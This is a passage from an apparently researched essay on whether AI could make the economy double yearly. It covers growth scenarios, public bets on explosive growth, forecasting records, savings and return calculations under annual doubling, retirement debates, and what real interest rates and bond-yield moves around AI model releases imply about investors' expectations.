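Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations and don't assign them probabilities. The share of work that AI does is one way to judge which scenario is closest. Their starting figures imply that AI does about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, that share rises more than twentyfold in three and a half years. On the paper's curves, it reaches about 2 percent at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Almost all the difference in output between the scenarios comes after 2027, so we can't tell from today's GDP figures which one the economy is in.

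The model leaves out several forces that could make growth faster or slower. It has no robots doing physical work, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also has no way for research to speed up automation, so the extreme scenario raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which includes this feedback and in which output becomes infinite within six years. The feedback explains much of the difference between the two results. Growth could also be slower than the model predicts, because it can't produce a slump in which unemployed workers stop spending, the danger that worried Imas.

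The paper also suggests that people's beliefs about AI don't match their growth forecasts. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely firms would use it and how much it would raise productivity. Putting the median answers into the model gave output 8 percent higher by 2030, or more than one extra percentage point of growth a year. Yet the members of the public who forecast growth directly in Karger's survey expected 2.4 percent, no more than the recent average. Either the model overstates AI's effects or people don't account for their views on AI when they forecast growth.

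### Betting on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American output per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho, which is odds of four to one.

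The terms exclude several ways of winning by accident. The bettors use official figures corrected for inflation, and output must be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices.

At these odds the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower, so 20 percent isn't an agreed estimate. Money matters less to people who have become much richer, so someone who wins only in a boom should want a chance above 20 percent before betting. MacAskill has avoided part of this problem by asking Moll to pay any winnings to a charity working on AI risks.

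Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) takes Moll's side but treats the disagreement as genuine. By November the bet had grown or gained a second version. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes stakes of $80,000 against $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joining MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson betting against them. Hanson's 2001 model has a fully automated economy doubling in about a year, so he presumably objects to the date.

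The bet's threshold is much lower than annual doubling, but even the extreme Anthropic scenario would barely reach it. Growth of 15 percent in total output means slightly less than 15 percent per person when the population is growing.

An older bet requires more growth but allows more time. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043. The odds are again four to one, with stakes of $4,000 against $1,000 in shares of an American index fund, bought at July 2023 prices, so the payment would grow if a boom raised share prices.

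### A fast-growing sector in a slow-growing economy

American output grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and productivity grew by about 1 percent. Neither rate is unusual. Karger and colleagues use both as the baseline for their survey.

The AI sector has been growing far faster. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put it at about $250 billion in 2025, in a paper summarised in Import AI, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more for the same money. When the economists also counted software improvements, AI output grew about 24-fold in each of the last two years.

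That last figure comes mainly from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a test, together with assumptions about how much cheaper training has become. Someone who gets 24 times as many answers doesn't get 24 times as much value, particularly if most of the extra answers are to questions that weren't worth asking at the old price.

Much of the contrast between the sector and the economy comes from size, since $250 billion is less than 1 percent of an economy of about $30 trillion a year. Falling prices also contribute. If a firm's AI spending rises from $100 one year to $150 the next, while the price of an answer of a given quality falls by 94 percent, the firm gets 25 times as many answers for 50 percent more money.

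GDP also counts only final products, to avoid counting the same work twice. A bank's payment for AI is a cost of doing business, so it adds to GDP only when the bank provides more or better services. If the bank uses AI to write longer internal reports, output hardly changes. Even if statisticians treated all the extra AI answers as final output, a rough calculation suggests that a sector this small would add only a few percentage points to growth. Better statistics might therefore show faster growth than the official figures do, but they wouldn't show explosive growth.

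According to a news item in EconoTimes, capital spending related to AI contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters through September 2026. That is more than half of the economy's usual annual growth. But the figure measures spending on building AI, not what people produce with it. Spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so if firms kept building at the same pace next year, the contribution would fall to about zero.

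By 2030, either growth in AI spending will have slowed or AI will have become a major part of output. If spending on AI computing doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would reach $7 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the economy. The economist Gad Levanon, whose forecast EconoTimes also reports, expects a second investment boom in products that AI makes possible, such as driverless lorries and digital tutors. But he forecasts average economic growth of only 3 to 4 percent through 2031, provided there is no recession.

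### Whether forecasts of output are too low as well

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Adding up to a year to the leaders' dates would have produced good forecasts.

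Some forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were far too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as those that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

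Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and, at least at first, how quickly people would adopt AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. People used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent.

Forecasts of total output have done better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This is only weak evidence in the economists' favor, because output would have looked much the same by now in any of the Anthropic scenarios. Even in the extreme one, AI does very little of the economy's work in 2026.

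Karger's results give a rough estimate of how much it matters if forecasters are wrong about AI progress. If the rapid scenario were certain, economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, and AI experts' from 3 to 5.3 percent. An error about capabilities alone can't turn these forecasts into explosive growth. The forecasters would also have to be wrong about how quickly firms use AI, or about how much the few tasks that still need humans would limit growth, and no data yet settle either question.

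There are reasons to suspect an error in that direction. The economists drew their evidence on adoption from electricity and computers, which firms had to fit into work done by people. A machine that can take over a whole job may require less reorganization, and AI could help with it. On the other hand, revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of world output, and early adopters tend to be the firms and workers who find a technology easiest to use. Fast growth in AI revenue could mark the start of explosive economic growth or of an ordinary large industry.

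### What no survey or model gives

No survey or model described above gives a probability for annual doubling. Karger and colleagues asked for growth rates with high and low estimates, but their published distributions group together everything above 10 percent, so the charts show that some experts forecast faster growth but not how much faster. Korinek and colleagues present scenarios without probabilities, as does GATE. Studies in Cunningham's collection report how much growth a set of assumptions would produce, but not how likely those assumptions are.

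Other estimates are for explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year, so they set an upper limit on the probability that the economy doubles in a year. Davidson gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds, assuming very capable AI. In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in *Asterisk*, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI can do the vast majority of today's tasks, while Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. Interest rates and share prices provide a separate check because they reflect investors' expectations.

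These limits don't show how the probability of growth above 30 percent is divided between a doubling in two and a half years and a doubling in one. Clancy came closest to specifying this, and placed most of the probability near the low end of the growth range.

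## What one year's income becomes when it is invested

Nobody has published a probability for annual doubling, but its effect on savings can mostly be calculated. Suppose someone who earns $60,000 a year invests a full year's pay just as the economy starts to double annually, in a fund that owns a tiny share of all the world's capital. If the fund earns 100 percent a year after inflation, the same rate at which output grows, the investment will be worth $61.4 million after ten years.

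Scott Alexander gave a shorter version of this calculation in *Open Thread 415*, a January 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. Both calculations assume that investments grow exactly as fast as the economy, which may not be true. A dollar amount is also a poor guide to how well off the saver would be, because so much else would have changed.

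### Goods, shares of wealth and years of wages

If average prices stay level, $61.4 million buys 1,024 times as much as $60,000 does, but prices wouldn't all move together. At $30 an hour, $60,000 now pays for 2,000 hours of a carer's time. If wages double every year along with output, an hour of care costs $30,720 after ten years, and the $61.4 million pays for the same 2,000 hours. Likewise, if land prices keep pace with output, the $61.4 million buys only as much land as $60,000 does now. For average prices to stay level while care and land become so much more expensive, machine-made goods have to become cheaper, so the investment would buy more than 1,024 times as many cars or phones.

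As a share of all wealth, the investment hasn't grown. If the world's capital is worth about three years of output, or $300 trillion, then $60,000 is one part in five billion. Ten years later the total is about $307,000 trillion, and $61.4 million is still one part in five billion. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a prediction that if everybody had equally good AI investment advisers, everybody would earn the same return, and today's ranking of rich and poor would freeze.

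How many years of pay the investment is worth depends on what happens to wages. If pay doubles every year too, the $61.4 million is worth one year's pay, as the original investment was. If pay stands still, it is worth 1,024 years' pay. If the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent, it is worth 12 years' pay. Pay might also fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live on at roughly one in three within 20 years.

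The table repeats the calculation for savers who earn other returns while output doubles every year for ten years.

| Yearly return | Value of $60,000 after ten years | Share of all wealth (start = 1) | Years of pay, if pay doubles yearly | Years of pay, if pay stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $98,000 | 0.002 | less than a day | 1.6 |
| 60 percent | $6.6 million | 0.11 | 0.11 | 110 |
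| 100 percent | $61.4 million | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 265 percent | $25 billion | 410 | 410 | 420,000 |

Someone who earns a 60 percent return each year is 110 times richer after ten years, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. Someone who lent a year's income for ten years at 5 percent, before anyone expected a boom, gets back more than they lent, but if carers' pay has kept up with output, the money no longer buys a day of a carer's time.

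The result depends on when the boom starts as well as on the return. If the economy grew normally for five years, with investments earning 5 percent a year, and then doubled every year for the next five, the $60,000 would grow to about $2.5 million, one twenty-fifth of the original result.

Saving early also matters much more if pay stands still. If pay doubles every year, someone who saves a tenth of it each year ends the decade with savings equal to one year's pay at that point. Each of the ten contributions makes up an equal share, because the later ones are larger and the earlier ones grow for longer. If pay stands still, the same saving rate produces $12.3 million, half of it from the first year's $6,000.

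### When capital earns more than the economy grows

Return and growth can differ widely because owners don't reinvest everything they earn. In the AK model, capital grows at the rate s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output per dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 40 percent and δ is 10 percent, A must be 2.75 for the economy to double every year. Then $100 of capital produces $275 of output in a year and loses $10 to wear. The owners reinvest $110, which leaves them with $200 of capital, and consume the other $165. Their return is the $275 minus the $10, or 265 percent.

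An owner in this economy who consumes the same fraction of wealth as the others turns $60,000 into $61.4 million in ten years. An owner who consumes nothing ends up with $25 billion and a share of all wealth 410 times as large as before. So equal returns wouldn't keep the ranking of rich and poor fixed unless people also consumed equal fractions of their wealth. For this reason, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Phil Trammell's blog, argues that when machines replace workers, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were already rich and, among them, to those who save most.

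The return exceeds growth whenever capital's income is larger than investment, because owners earn that income minus depreciation, while capital grows by investment minus depreciation. If workers in the example received 60 percent of output, owners would get $110 for every $100 of capital, which is what the economy invests, so the return and the growth rate would both be 100 percent. For the average return to be lower than growth, workers would have to finance part of the investment out of their wages. Under full automation there are hardly any wages, and owners can't invest more than capital's income, so the average return can't stay below the growth rate.

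A particular saver can still do worse than the average. A 40 percent tax on investment gains would turn a 100 percent return into a 60 percent one. New companies could also reduce existing investors' return to 60 percent. Suppose total wealth doubles in a year, investors reinvest everything, and a fifth of the new total consists of stakes that founders received for starting firms. The investors then hold $160 for every $100 they began with. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this problem by assuming that ordinary households can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones.

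The gains could also go mainly to whoever owns something scarce. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) adds a third input to capital and labour, one that is essential to production and hard to expand. When firms unexpectedly become able to replace workers with productive robots, they compete for money to buy them, which pushes up interest rates, at least at first. As capital multiplies, the third input becomes the bottleneck and takes a growing share of income. A fund that held only ordinary machines and buildings would then fall behind one that also held the scarce input.

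A saver's capital could also lag because it becomes obsolete. The economist Brian Albrecht's blog post *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that the progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's AI obsolete, which raises depreciation. In the AK example, raising depreciation from 10 to 50 percent would lower the return to 225 percent and growth to 60 percent, so the average owner's return would still be far above the growth rate. An owner whose machines became obsolete faster than average would earn less.

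Returns as high as 265 percent would also attract competition. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that investors race to start a promising project before their rivals do, so they start it as soon as it earns the going rate and lose most of what it could have earned above that rate. Very high returns would therefore last only if even the least attractive funded project earned them. That would require a technology that made nearly every kind of capital more productive. Full automation might do so, but Hanson doubted that any single invention could.

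### The return that savers would ask for

Technology determines what capital can earn, but people also have to be willing to save. Someone who expects to be twice as rich next year has little reason to save now unless the return is high. Economists describe this choice with two numbers. The weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's is β, which is commonly set to 0.96. The other number, γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

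For a person who consumes c in a year, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ). Giving up a dollar this year therefore costs c₀^(−γ). Next year it brings back R dollars, where R is the gross return (the original dollar plus what it earned), and each of them is worth β × c₁^(−γ). If saving is worth more than it costs, people save more, and if it is worth less, they save less. They stop adjusting when the two sides are equal:

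c₀^(−γ) = β × R × c₁^(−γ), which gives R = (c₁ ÷ c₀)^γ ÷ β.

If consumption grows at the same rate g as the economy, then R = (1 + g)^γ ÷ β. If the economy doubles every year and β is 0.96, R is 2 ÷ 0.96, or 2.08, when γ is 1, and 4 ÷ 0.96, or 4.17, when γ is 2. Savers would require a return of 108 percent in the first case and 317 percent in the second. The 265 percent return in the AK example is consistent with a γ of about 1.8.

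The same formula gives the fraction of their wealth that people who live on capital would consume. With R at 2.08, someone with $100 has to leave $96 invested to have $200 a year later, and can consume $4. With R at 4.17, they only have to leave $48 invested, and can consume $52. Their wealth still doubles every year, although at ordinary returns, consuming 52 percent of it each year would soon use up nearly all of it.

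| γ | Return savers ask for if consumption doubles yearly | Wealth consumed each year | Growth if A is 2.75 and depreciation 10 percent | Saving rate at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 percent | 4 percent | 250 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 317 percent | 52 percent | 87 percent | 35 percent |
| 4 | 1,567 percent | 88 percent | 37 percent | 17 percent |

The last two columns keep the technology of the AK example, in which capital earns 265 percent, but let people choose how much to save. With γ at 1, they save nearly everything and the economy more than triples each year. With γ at 4, the value Chen uses, they consume most of their income and the economy grows 37 percent a year, even though the technology would allow it to double.

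Hanson's essay uses a simpler form of the same condition, r = p + a × g, where r is the return, p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3 percent), a plays the role of γ, and g is the growth rate. Hanson thinks evolution favoured people with an a of about 1, which would keep the return only slightly above growth however fast the economy grows. The puzzle is that this leaves almost no consumption. If savers accept a 108 percent return and owners receive everything that capital yields, they have to reinvest $100 of every $108 they earn to double their capital each year.

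Hanson answers that other people have to receive part of the yield, for example by copying an idea that an investor paid to develop. If investors kept half, projects would have to yield 217 percent in total, and the economy could double by investing 46 percent of its income net of depreciation. Wages can also pass part of the yield to other people, since workers consume part of what capital helps to produce. Very fast growth with a modest return to investors therefore requires large benefits for people who didn't invest.

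### Whether retirement saving would still matter

In January 2026 Elon Musk told the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI, robots and cheap energy to remove any limit on goods, services and education. He also expects that within five years people without savings will get better medical care than anyone can get now, and that everyone will have a universal "you can have whatever you want" income. Only 55 percent of American adults have savings that would cover three months of expenses, according to the same article, so many Americans would have little to fall back on if the forecast is wrong.

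Whether Musk is right depends partly on how fast the economy grows, and he has backed very different rates. In September 2026 Musk forecast that the world economy would more than double in less than ten years. At one doubling per decade, it would be four times its present size after twenty years. If investments grew at the same rate, $60,000 would become $240,000, a useful addition to a pension. World output per person would be about $48,000 a year, and sharing 1 percent of output equally would give each person $480 a year. But Musk also endorsed Douglas's post about economic doublings, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. After ten annual doublings, the same 1 percent would be worth about $120,000 a year per person. Savings become unnecessary only if growth is far faster than one doubling per decade and someone also distributes part of the proceeds.

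Alexander thinks somebody would support people who had saved nothing. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, and after hundredfold growth 1 percent of wealth would be enough to keep those people as well off as they are today. That is a reasonable guess about a rich country with a working welfare state, but it is much less certain for people in countries that own little of the AI industry.

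The economist Allison Schrager (2026) disagreed with Musk in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026). She considers two hopeful outcomes likely. In one, AI resembles railways and electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2 percent a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. In the other, AI speeds up invention itself. It might cure cancer, and people would then need money for a longer retirement. They would also want carers, whose wages would probably rise. A third possibility is that the data centres don't pay off and share prices fall for years, in which case people would need their savings.

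Schrager's hopeful cases fall well short of explosive growth, but the argument about carers gets stronger as growth speeds up. Suppose a retiree earns a 100 percent annual return and spends $30,000 a year on goods whose prices don't change and $30,000 on care. Paying for the goods forever takes $60,000 today, because the $30,000 left after this year's spending doubles to $60,000 by next year. If carers' pay also doubles every year, savings for care grow only as fast as its price, so twenty years of care takes $600,000. Longer lives would add almost nothing to the cost of goods, but each extra year of care would cost another $30,000 in today's money. If people were happy to have robots as carers, most of this difference would disappear.

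Musk has a better argument, which is that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The table shows what the first dollar saved is worth after ten years of annual doubling, compared with a dollar spent today, if it earns 100 percent a year and β is 0.96.

| What happens to the saver's other income | If γ is 1 | If γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It rises 1,024-fold, like output | 0.66 | 0.0006 |
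| It stands still | 681 | 681 |
| It falls by half | 1,362 | 2,723 |
| The saver doesn't survive | 0 | 0 |

Someone sure of a full share in the boom would do better to spend the money now, because they will soon be so rich that the savings would make little difference to them. But savings are worth hundreds of times as much to someone whose income doesn't rise. Even a 1 in 100 chance of that would add nearly 7 to the average value of a saved dollar, ten times what the first row contributes.

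The same reasoning gives little support for saving a great deal. Someone who has already invested $60,000, and whose pay has not changed, has $61.4 million after ten years. If γ is 1, they will consume about 4 percent of it a year, about 40 times their old income, and an extra dollar saved at the start is worth about $16. If γ is 2, they will consume about 31 percent a year, and the extra dollar is worth less than a cent. Alexander reaches a similar view without the calculation. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass" unless they get rich before AI does all the work. He later added that raising one's wealth from six digits to eight before the boom would bring little but pride, except perhaps for someone who could become a literal oligarch.

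The savings a person needs depend largely on whether they lose their job before the boom or during it. If returns are 100 percent a year from the day they stop work, savings worth two years of spending last forever. Someone who loses their job ten years before the boom, and whose savings earn 3 percent a year until then, needs a little over ten years of spending. With only $60,000 and spending of $30,000 a year, they would run out after two years and have nothing left to invest when the boom began. Alexander is otherwise relaxed about the future of the poor, but makes an exception for this case because people's money could run out before the bad years end. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, also recommends building up substantial savings as a buffer against a collapse in the value of human work, a precaution he says would be useful even if AGI took much longer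 to arrive.

Shares in AI companies might protect people better than other savings. In an example from Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, AI raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. If share prices rose in proportion to dividends, $60,000 of AI shares would become $192,000, and the same amount of other shares would become $72,000. Either investment would need to reach $90,000 to keep its share of the economy. But buyers who foresee this pay more for AI shares beforehand, so they get less protection. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and says in the preface that one of its results, about households that try to block AI, is wrong as stated. The dividend figures don't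 depend on that result because they follow directly from the assumptions.

The risk that AI kills everyone is a reason to spend more now, because people may not live to use their savings, but it changes the sums less than one might expect. If γ is 1, a 1 percent risk each year raises the return that savers require from 108 to about 110 percent. A 10 percent risk each year raises it to 131 percent and leaves a one in three chance of surviving the decade. That would cut every figure in the table by about two thirds, but the first dollar saved would still be worth more than 200 to someone whose income stood still. In Chen's model, too, a higher risk of extinction makes AI shares less attractive as protection. Schrager accepts that Musk would be right if AI killed us all, but doesn't think anyone should plan a retirement around that possibility.

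### Saving as a race to own AI workers

All these calculations assume that each household decides how much to save without considering what others save. Saving could become a contest if the people who are rich when AI arrives get control of the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models such a contest. In the model, AI takes over all human work at an unknown date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The AI workers do exactly as much work as people did before, and their wages go to the households that control them. Each household's share of the AI workers depends on its wealth on the day AI arrives.

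A number called λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of the AI workers. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share, as if the government had given each person a replacement for their own labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more wealth than average gets 10 percent more AI workers. At higher values, the richest households get most of them. Maresca took the likely arrival dates for the AI from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the next few years than Cotra's do.

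| Interest rate in the first year | 1-year loans, Cotra's dates | 30-year loans, Cotra's dates | 1-year loans, Metaculus dates | 30-year loans, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no contest) | 3.1 percent | 7.2 percent | 3.1 percent | 5.7 percent |
| λ = 1 | 9.9 percent | 12.2 percent | 16.3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| λ = 2 | 10.5 percent | 12.9 percent | 17.7 percent | 14.1 percent |
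| λ = 4 | 10.9 percent | 13.3 percent | 18.5 percent | 15.4 percent |

These are real interest rates before AI arrives, when the economy is still growing normally. They rise because lenders give up the chance to own capital, which in this model brings a claim on AI workers as well as its ordinary return, and they want compensation for both. Meanwhile, households build up so much capital that its ordinary return falls. In most models the interest rate and the return on capital are equal, but here they diverge until AI arrives.

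Households in the model start by saving about 80 percent of output, which is like living on $12,000 of a $60,000 income. They save this much to gain a larger share of the AI workers' future wages. Those wages are worth about 63 years of output once the economy has settled into fast growth, according to a rough calculation with Maresca's settings (γ of 1 and β of 0.99), while the capital itself is worth only about one year of output. Because every household saves more for the same reason, nobody's share changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less.

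Without the contest, households in the model behave much as Musk recommends. They expect to be rich whatever they do, so for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces and run down its capital. Whether households save nothing or 80 percent depends entirely on whether the gains go equally to everyone or to those who already have wealth.

Maresca reports that interest rates settle at about 35 percent once AI arrives. With the same settings, the household formula gives a gross return of 1.30 ÷ 0.99, or an interest rate of about 31 percent. Both rates are only slightly above the 30 percent growth rate, as they must be when γ is 1.

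Maresca accepts that a saving rate of 80 percent is extreme and that people would probably respond less strongly in reality. All households in the model follow AI forecasts closely, which few people do. A saver with $60,000 would also be competing with billionaires, and the model can't show how that would turn out because all its households start with the same wealth.

The most important simplification is that nobody can build more AI workers, so extra saving only changes who owns the existing ones. In the AK economy, by contrast, savings pay for additional machine workers, and someone who had no wealth when AI arrived could still buy them later at what they cost to make. Saving 80 percent of output would make that whole economy grow faster, and it might bring AI sooner by paying for data centres. There would be more of a race if more of AI's value came from things that money can't reproduce,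 such as a leading company's position or the land and power its data centres need.

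## What interest rates and share prices say about expected growth

Interest rates depend partly on how much people want to save, so beliefs about a coming boom should affect them years before it starts. In January 2023 economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to test predictions about AI. They argued that if investors expected explosive growth soon, long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they were.

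Someone who earns $60,000 a year and is sure their income will double every year could borrow another $60,000 today at 3 percent after inflation, spend it, and repay about $81,000 ten years later out of an income of $61 million. Many people would want such loans and few would want to make them, so lenders could charge much more. With the essay's parameter values, the household saving condition implies a real interest rate of 3 percent when growth is 2 percent a year, and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent.

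The prospect of extinction should raise interest rates too, because people have less reason to save if nobody will be left to use the savings. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this, so they looked at how people act when their own lives are at risk. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of a disaster that destroys property but leaves people alive probably lowers interest rates, since people save more to get through it.

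Chow and colleagues studied government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, using data that start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. When real interest rates on these bonds were higher, economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher too. This is only a correlation, and it comes from overlapping periods in four similar countries whose growth moves together.

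A later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), tries to isolate the effect of expected growth on real interest rates. It compares changes in real rates with changes in professional forecasts of long-run growth, and with bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. It also uses inflation forecasts for 89 countries to estimate real rates where governments don't sell inflation-linked bonds. In each case, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link, but many used short-term rates, which central banks raise and lower to manage the business cycle.

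At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who bet on rising rates could make a fortune. The researchers estimated the mispricing in American government bonds alone at $1 trillion or more.

### Long-term rates in late 2026

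Real rates have risen a good deal since then. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.9 percent, the highest at auction for that maturity since July 2002, according to the German news item *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The real yield is the yearly return, after inflation, to a buyer who keeps the bond until it is repaid, and it rises when the bond's price falls. TIPSWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that 30-year inflation-linked bonds sold at a real yield of almost 3 percent in August.

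Chow and colleagues fitted a straight line to their data, which implied American growth of 2.6 percent a year for the ten years after 2022. At a real interest rate of 2.9 percent, the same line implies growth of about 4 percent a year, which is faster than most economists forecast but far from explosive.

The rise has other explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the American tariff announcement and again after the war between the United States and Iran began. In November investors also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its interest rate to bring down inflation, which had reached 3.8 percent.

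The real rate is uncertain. An ordinary ten-year bond yielded 5.05 percent at the time of the November auction, so it would pay the same as an inflation-linked one if inflation averaged 2.15 percent. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports TIPSWatch's view that this is unrealistically low, because inflation has averaged about 3.4 percent over the past decade. If inflation stayed at that rate, the ordinary bond would earn only about 1.6 percent after inflation.

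Halperin still thinks investors don't expect explosive growth soon. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he pointed out that the 30-year real rate, then 2.75 percent, was high compared with the last 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He takes this as evidence against growth of 30 percent in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty. He doesn't think interest rates could show whether investors expect growth of 5 percent rather than 2 or 3. He also considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run.

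### How bond yields move when AI companies release models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) found that American government bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. If faster AI progress means faster growth, yields should rise when a new model turns out better than people expected. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real yields also fell. The drop usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers sometimes have early access.

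Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the drop by running the same analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, results as extreme as the real one appeared about 4 percent of the time in the window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in the longer window. A different test, which shifts the yield data in time, gave 8 and 15 percent. The finding is suggestive but not secure, partly because 16 of the releases came in 2025, so most trading days that year fell into several windows.

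Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasters on Metaculus reacted. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. For these, the random dates matched the real result less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent in the longer one. The pattern held when they left out any single release or controlled for other economic news.

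In the simplest model, which Chow and colleagues start from, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Each release would have cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts to expected growth add up to about 1.5 points, most of the 2 percent at which rich economies usually grow. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic during an AI boom, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

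A lower chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone wouldn't change the ratio of their prices, but the ratio for longer-term bonds did change around the releases.

The 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* answered "No" in response to an earlier version of a study by Andrews and Farboodi, who now conclude almost the reverse. Because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have nothing to do with AI companies, they think investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, though the data can't show which effects investors expect.

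### AI and the natural rate of interest

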